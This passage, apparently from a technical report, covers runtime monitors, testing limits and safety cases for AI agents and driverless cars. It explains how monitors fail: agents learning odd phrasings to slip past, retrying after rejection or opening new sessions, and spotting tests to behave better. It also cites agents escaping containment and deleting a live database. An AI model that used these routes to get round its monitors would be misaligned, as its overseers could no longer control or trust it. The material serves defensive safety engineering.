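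The finding matters most where one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers and found that the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted mistakes that they also made. Goel and colleagues report that a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the small Qwen model 41 percent. A model that reviews a coding agent's commands may similarly approve commands it would have written itself.

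More recent studies also find strong correlations. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but on a test with four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right about as often.

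*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors in forecasting. If n forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. Three such models are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

### Diversity that helps

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains why using models from different companies is weak evidence that the models are independent. Companies train their models on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same base model, and test on the same benchmarks. The models in a group also judge every result against the same specification, so a mistake in the specification affects them all.

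Safeguards are more likely to fail separately if they use different information or work on different principles. A safety system that relies on the main system's perception of the road will miss what the main system misses, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving it its own sensors, or at least its own perception software. The lidar detector that Bansal and colleagues describe goes further. It uses no training data, so it cannot have learned the same blind spot as the camera system. Heavy snow can still affect both, and using two separate perception systems also produces more false alarms.

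Fixed rules avoid the faults that come from training but cover fewer hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing against side collisions at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a second learned system between the main one and the brakes. Like the limitation system in a nuclear plant, this second system would make emergency stops rarer without being part of the guarantee.

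Different training data is a weaker form of diversity. A second scan classifier trained on scans from other hospitals may avoid a fault that came from one hospital's scanner, but a faint bleed is hard for both classifiers to detect. Designers should check for this benefit by testing the second classifier on the cases that the first one missed.

For each pair of safeguards, a designer can list the events that would defeat both.

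| Safeguards | What could defeat both |
|---|---|
| The coding agent's training and a second model that reviews its commands | A hidden instruction in a file that both models read |
| A database account that cannot delete, and backups | One administrator password that controls both |
| Two people who approve each change | The same misleading description of the change |
| A camera detector and a lidar detector | Heavy snow, or the loss of a shared power supply |

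Some of these causes are cheap to remove, for instance by putting the backups under a separate password.

### When a rejected component tries again

A monitor's error rate can mislead even when there is only one monitor. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper, consider a monitor that wrongly allows 5 percent of unsafe proposals. If the learned component can make another proposal after each rejection, and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k unsafe proposals gets through is

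1 − 0.95ᵏ

This probability is 40 percent after ten tries and 92 percent after fifty. Many planners and agents routinely try something else after a rejection, so the component does not have to be malicious for this to happen.

Independent errors make repeated tries more dangerous. If the monitor always makes the same error about the same situation, fifty tries are no more dangerous than one. But if it wrongly allows 5 percent of unsafe proposals and its errors never overlap, at least one of ten tries will succeed half the time. A designer who does not know how the errors are related has to assume this worst case. To keep the total risk of fifty tries at 5 percent, the monitor can then wrongly allow at most 0.1 percent of unsafe proposals.

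Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor certify the whole set of allowed actions before it considers any proposal. The relevant error rate is then the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. If it contains none, the component proposing actions can make any number of attempts without getting an unsafe one approved. They prove that only this kind of guarantee limits the risk of executing an unsafe proposal regardless of which component makes the proposals.

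Suppose a car's sensors place an obstacle between 40 and 60 m ahead. With the braking figures used earlier, a car travelling at about 17 m/s can stop within 40 m. The monitor therefore allows every speed up to 17 m/s and rejects every higher one, however many the planner suggests. Given this range, the monitor's calculation adds no further chance of error.

The risk still adds up over time. If each of 1,000 successive sets has a 0.1 percent chance of containing an unsafe action, the chances sum to 100 percent and the bound guarantees nothing. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend an estimate of the system's state that has a known probability of being correct throughout the operation. If Γ is the chance that this estimate is ever wrong, and η is the chance that the fallback or another part of the design fails, the chance of a violation is at most Γ + η. The estimate has to be right about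 every part of the state at once. If 13 measurements each have an independent 95 percent chance of lying within their stated ranges, the chance that all 13 do is only 51 percent.

The component must also be unable to bypass the monitor or loosen its check, for instance by reporting high confidence. The Simplex architecture meets these conditions in its classical form, in which the monitor knows the exact state and considers one proposal at a time. The proof covers a single monitor, so it does not show how to add up the risks of several monitors that control different outputs.

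Certifying a set is practical for speeds, steering angles or a short list of database commands, but nobody can list every harmless program that a coding agent might write. The designer can instead limit the number of tries. If the system stops after three rejections and alerts a person, the 5 percent monitor lets an unsafe proposal through at most 15 percent of the time. The limit should apply to the whole task, or the agent could start a new session and get three more tries.

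### Situations that a monitor cannot tell apart

Suppose that deleting a table is harmless in a test database and disastrous in the live one, and that the monitor has to decide which of the two it is looking at. Wan and colleagues prove that for every possible monitor

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance that the monitor allows the deletion in the live database, and β is the chance that it refuses the deletion in the test database. This β is different from the common share above. δ measures how well the monitor's evidence distinguishes the two databases, from 0 if the evidence looks the same in both to 1 if it always differs.

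If the live and test databases look identical to a monitor, it cannot block 95 percent of the dangerous deletions in the live one without also blocking at least 95 percent of the harmless deletions in the test one. To meet the same target when δ is 0.3, any monitor with the same evidence must block at least 65 percent of the harmless deletions, however intelligent it is.

The designer can still make the system safe by giving the agent credentials that work only on the test copy, which rules out the dangerous situation in advance. The agent can also take an action that is acceptable in both databases, such as copying the table to an archive before anyone decides whether to delete it. If there is no such action, the system has to fall back on stopping or asking a person.

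An attacker can create this kind of ambiguity on purpose. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies learned controllers for mobile phone networks, where the monitor relies partly on reports from handsets. An attacker doesn't need to forge a report, because a handset can truthfully report a problem that its owner has caused. Al-Eryani proves that if an attacker controls too many channels, a safe and an unsafe course of events can produce identical measurements.

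Monitors benefit from measurements that the attacker cannot influence. In Al-Eryani's example network, adding trusted counters inside the base station, for a total of three, raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six. The exact result assumes noiseless measurements. A monitor that reads only the agents' messages cannot tolerate any corrupted channels, because the agents can corrupt every channel it reads. A company that monitors a coding agent should therefore also give the monitor the database's log, which the agent cannot edit.

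### Safeguards against a component that adapts

Valves and relays fail from wear at a rate that engineers can measure and use in later calculations. They do not change in response to a safeguard, but a learned component can, and so can a person who uses it for an attack. Al-Eryani makes this distinction for the monitor's measurements, where random errors have a rate but those caused by an adversary do not.

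Suppose a monitor misses 1 percent of harmful commands because they are written in an unusual way. If developers train the agent with this monitor in place and reward it for finishing tasks, the agent loses reward when a command is blocked. It may learn to avoid harmful commands, or it may learn to write them in the unusual way, which would raise the monitor's miss rate even though the monitor hasn't changed. Current agents have already found ways around safeguards meant to contain them, both in tests and in real incidents such as the one in July 2026.

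Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a simple form of this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), asking which learning rules are unaffected when people sometimes interrupt the agent. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, staff have to switch the robot off and carry it back indoors. The staff want the robot to keep choosing the outdoor job, but it may learn to stay inside because its trips often end early.

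The outcome depends on how the robot estimates the value of going outside. Two common learning rules, Sarsa and Q-learning, move this estimate towards different targets:

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′)  Q-learning: r + γ max over a of Q(s′, a)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, Q is the estimated value of an action in a state, and γ discounts later rewards. Sarsa uses a′, the action that comes next, even if it is an interruption, while Q-learning uses the best action available. Suppose carrying boxes is worth 10, sorting is worth 7 and an interrupted trip is worth nothing. If r is zero and discounting is ignored, Sarsa's estimate for going outside is 5, so the robot stays indoors, whereas Q-learning's estimate is 10, so the robot goes out.

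Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. Sarsa is not, but it becomes safely interruptible if its target uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions must sometimes not occur, which is acceptable in a simulator but not when an interruption is needed to prevent real harm, such as a fall from a cliff.

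The result covers what an agent learns from being interrupted, but not an agent that already knows about the off switch, for example from text it has read, and plans around it. Developers also usually train language models with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from what the model actually did, so they cannot assume the Q-learning guarantee applies.

Developers can reduce the pressure on a model to evade a monitor by keeping the monitor out of training, so that its alarms never affect the reward. But if they keep retraining the model until the monitor stops raising alarms, they are selecting for models whose problems it misses, and its earlier error rate no longer applies.

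## Test the design and decide whether it is safe enough

The failure rates in these calculations usually come from tests. Tests can establish a moderate failure rate within weeks, but the number of trials needed grows as the acceptable rate falls, and soon exceeds what a company could run.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent and resemble real use. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually ask how high p could be before such a clean record becomes unlikely, meaning that it has less than a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

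p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives the earlier figure of 3,000 clean trials for 95 percent confidence in a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands. If one trial fails, the same claim needs about 4,700 trials in total. A limit of one failure in a billion hours needs three billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still take 340 years.

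Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. If a system just meets this target, testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. Even with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

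Testing is more practical for software that acts rarely and can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day, running ten tests a second would cut the testing time to 1.3 years. This might help with an emergency shutdown system, but flight control software handles about ten inputs a second, so testing at that rate would save no time. Someone also has to check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than running the test.

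Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to extrapolate how failure rates change as programmers remove faults. For one program, the trend reached the target only after 23 repairs, and the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Returns diminish because common faults appear first, leaving rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

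The targets themselves are reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a critical aircraft system fails once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that, according to another part of the standard, ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

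Some systems need much less dependability. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons already fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. An assessor should therefore decide what failure rate is acceptable before looking at the results, and compare that rate with how often failures happen without the system.

### When earlier evidence stops counting

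After a repair, testers want to know that the software is at least as reliable as it was before the last failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that testers can know this only if the repair added no new fault, and that a bad repair can increase the failure rate by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence except to run the repaired software for a long time. They were writing about programs in which a repair may change a few lines. Retraining can change every weight in a model, so the old model's failure-free record is weaker evidence about the new one. A tester who assumes nothing about how similar the two models are has to count failure-free operation from zero again.

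A change in use has a similar effect even if the model stays the same. Suppose a coding agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious error, but only 30 of them last more than an hour. Even if the agent made serious errors on almost 10 percent of long tasks, it would have a 5 percent chance of completing all 30 without one. If long tasks then make up a fifth of the tasks it gets in use, almost 2 percent of all tasks could end in a serious error, nearly 20 times the limit of about 0.1 percent that the tests seemed to establish.

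OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks, while staff had limited access to it, failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. The company now recommends that tests match the kinds and lengths of tasks in real use. It also reports that models that did better on tests based on real incidents behaved more safely afterwards.

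A system's surroundings can also change after testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without help from its test driver. If other drivers later learn that such cars always give way, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the million miles would then be of little use for estimating the risk.

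### Testing the safeguards

A company can reduce testing by measuring the main component and the safeguards separately. Suppose a taxi operator wants fewer than one serious crash in 10 million hours. Testing the whole car would take 30 million hours without a serious crash. Instead, the operator can test the driving system for 30,000 hours without a hazard to show that it creates less than one hazard in 10,000 hours. It can then test the safeguards on 3,000 staged hazards without a failure to show that they fail less than once in 1,000 hazards. Multiplying the two limits gives one crash in 10 million hours. The operator has 95 percent confidence in each limit, so it can be at least 90 percent confident that both hold.

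The multiplication is valid only if the staged hazards resemble the ones the driving system actually creates, including those that arise in conditions, such as low sun, that also blind the safeguards. Near misses from real driving are therefore a better source of test cases than a list of imagined hazards.

The table gives a basic test plan for the safeguards, with examples for the taxi and the coding agent.

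| Test | Driverless taxi | Coding agent | Figure to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inject faults | Freeze the camera image or delay the lidar data | Replace the model with a script that requests harmful commands | Share of faults after which the system reached a safe state |
| Count missed alarms | Stage hazards of every kind on the list | Give the monitor harmful commands in varied wording | Misses for each kind of hazard |
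| Count false alarms | Drive ordinary routes | Run ordinary tasks | Unnecessary stops per hour or per task |
| Time the switch | Measure from the fault to the first braking | Measure from the harmful command to the loss of access | The slowest time as well as the average |
| Start the fallback in bad states | Begin at full speed on a wet road | Begin halfway through moving customer records | Share of starts that ended safely |
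| Rehearse restoration | Reinstall the previous software version | Rebuild the database on a separate machine | Hours taken and records lost |

Testers can replace the model with a script that always requests the worst command, to check whether the protection depends on the model behaving well. They should also inject faults into the safeguards, for example by shutting down the monitor to see whether the agent stops or carries on unmonitored.

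The slowest switching time matters more than the average. The diving fighter aircraft in the earlier example lost 100 m of height every second. If tests show that its switch sometimes takes 0.8 seconds instead of the planned 0.5, the recovery has to start 30 m higher, even if the average is only 0.4 seconds. If a person is part of the response, the test has to include that person's reaction time.

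A fallback runs only after something has gone wrong, so testing it from a normal state shows little about how well it works. Testers can record the state in which the monitor hands over control and start the fallback from there, with faults such as worn brakes or a missing sensor. These tests would expose a system that overestimates its ability to recover, as ReGuard did.

Test results also help to set the monitor's threshold, as Zheng and colleagues propose in their research agenda. Testers then need new cases to measure the monitor's error rate, because they chose the threshold to suit the old ones. A past incident is a weaker test for the same reason if the designers have already studied it. OpenAI's designers had already studied the July attack when they checked their new monitoring against it.

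Unlike a brake or a valve, a capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this is hard to rule out by testing, since the model may react to a detail that appears only in tests. Replacing the model with a script avoids this problem when testing the safeguards, but it does not show how often the real model will need them.

An assessor should ask how many trials each figure is based on. A company that reports no missed alarms in 60 trials has shown only that the miss rate is probably below 5 percent. The assessor should also ask which versions of the model and the monitor were tested, since the company needs to repeat the tests whenever either changes. Most of these tests can run automatically before each update. Rehearsing a restoration takes staff time, so a company may do it monthly and after any change to the backups.

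### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A *safety case* connects test results to a decision about whether a system is safe enough, which the results alone don't settle. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and argue that both AI companies and governments could use them for the most capable models.

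The argument starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For the coding agent, the main claim might be that the agent will not permanently destroy more than an hour's worth of customer orders.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot delete the live database or its backups | Attempted deletions with every credential the agent can reach | Someone leaves an administrator's token in a file |
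| Staff can restore the data as it was an hour earlier | Monthly restorations on a separate machine | The backups stop running and nobody notices |
| Staff notice altered orders before the backups expire | Timed tests with deliberate alterations | An alteration too small for the checks to detect |

The company also has to explain in the safety case why these claims are enough. In this example, the agent can still alter orders, but staff will notice in time and have a good copy to restore. The last column lists what the company should watch during operation. If someone leaves a token in a file, the main claim no longer has support, even though the agent has done nothing wrong yet.

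A safety case can mislead if its writers set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In 2009 an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they missed the design faults behind the fire. A reviewer should therefore try to disprove the safety case, for instance by searching for a credential that the testers overlooked.

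The assessor can approve a limited trial and ask for more evidence before the fleet grows, provided that the people on the road would accept the trial's risk. If the evidence supports a crash rate below one in 100,000 hours, a fleet that drives a million hours a year could have ten crashes a year, but a 1,000-hour trial would have at most a 1 percent chance of a crash.

### Confidence in the model or in the system around it

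Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a safety case should rely as little as possible on the learned component. Testing cannot establish very low failure rates, so engineers who need such rates also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody yet understands large neural networks that well, so confidence has to come from simpler components that guard them.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the *dependability* perspective. They contrast it with a *trustworthiness* perspective, which relies on confidence in the model itself, gained through careful training, examination and built-in limits. They compare their approach to an older practice of surrounding commercial software of unknown quality with checks when engineers had to use it in a critical system. They accept that most real systems fall between the two perspectives. For example, a guard for a self-driving car may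 need a learned component to detect other vehicles. They suggest reducing such a guard's task by dividing the operational domain into narrow parts, and backing up the guard with a simpler one.

Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is strongest when a simple rule can prevent the harm. For example, a database account that cannot delete tables gives the same protection whichever model uses it. The argument is weaker for the taxi, whose guards have to perceive the road. It is weakest for a chatbot's medical advice, because a guard that could recognise every dangerous answer would need much of the medical knowledge the chatbot lacks. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that recovering from failures does not suit systems whose failure would be irreversible or catastrophic for society.

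Dalrymple and colleagues agree that testing is insufficient, but they want a mathematical guarantee about the AI's effects. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. For the coding agent, the world model would describe what each command does to the company's data, and the specification would forbid permanently losing an order. The verifier would check the agent's plan before any command ran.

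They compare AI today with early bridge building. About 25 percent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers with a better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison is evidence that theory helps, but a bridge does not choose its own actions, and its builders know most of the forces that will act on it.

The main objection is that the guarantee holds only inside the world model. PocketOS, the company whose agent deleted its live database, reportedly kept its backups on the same storage volume as the live data. A world model that placed them on separate volumes would have let the verifier prove that deleting the volume was recoverable, and the proof would have been mathematically correct. The possible error puts a limit on what any proof can achieve:

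P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the world model is right) + P(the world model is wrong)

If a proof shows that the probability of harm is one in a billion, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model it assumes is wrong about something important, we can conclude only that the overall probability of harm is at most about 1 percent.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by requiring the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification and to be conservative where it is uncertain. The verifier can also work with several possible world models at once. But the more possibilities a proof must cover, the fewer actions it permits. The car in the earlier example has to keep a 90 m gap on dry roads in case they are wet. There is also no way to be sure that the possibilities include the true situation. Zheng and colleagues add that when a system builds its world model from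 sensors, perception errors and unfamiliar conditions carry over into the model, so they recommend checking it.

The specification is also hard to write, because "harm" has no agreed formal definition. Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI speculative. That seems fair for a general-purpose agent in an open world, but the shields and reachability calculations described earlier already give this kind of guarantee for small systems. The guaranteed safe AI proposal also allows the guarantee to cover an AI together with the hardware and software around it, so a simple guard with its own proof would fit both approaches.

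### What laws and standards require

Laws and standards leave most of these choices to the company. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree throughout their life, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article gives technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this robustness, so a provider may choose another. It sets no maximum failure rate.

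These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ordinary coding agent would mostly fall outside the high-risk category, and road vehicles come under separate EU legislation.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in safety functions. It is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements that a company could be certified against. It divides AI technology into three classes, which are technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. It also discusses using a conventional safety function to protect equipment that an AI controls, which is the arrangement Bloomfield and Rushby prefer.

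UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a voluntary standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, calls for a full safety case. It lists many topics that the case must address but sets no required test mileage or pass mark. The company must also define *safety performance indicators*, measurements taken during operation that warn when a claim in the case may no longer be true. For instance, an indicator for the claim that the taxi detects pedestrians in time could count late detections. UL 4600 is the closest of the three documents to the approach described here, but the quality of the result depends heavily on who reviews the case.

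### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Safety cases usually concern a finished system. After the July attack, which happened during internal tests, OpenAI extended the idea to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any further reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

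*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes how OpenAI reviews a training run. The documentation has to cover the training itself, the isolation of the agents and the monitoring. Another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the argument that the run is safe and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the argument, and each of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The company also has to prepare a plan for pausing every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument.

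The dissent report addresses the weakness that the Nimrod case exposed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also call for tamper-proof records and for tracking whether models recognise tests, with limits that block a run, but they cover only reinforcement learning, not how staff or customers use models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before its release.

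The people with a veto all work for OpenAI, so outsiders need a way to check their judgement. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will assess its safeguards from inside. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of these assessments as "complementing our safety cases". One of the organisations, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about models working against their developers: that training did not reward this behaviour, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that it has not happened during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

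Some safety researchers consider the access OpenAI gives outside evaluators too narrow. In September, chief executive Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The restriction matters because employees often know about problems missing from the safety case.

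On 30 November OpenAI proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, beginning with evidence that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One of OpenAI's stated reasons was that a common rule would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity can indicate how capable a model is, but it does not measure how many harmful actions a monitor misses, so developers would still have to test for that separately.
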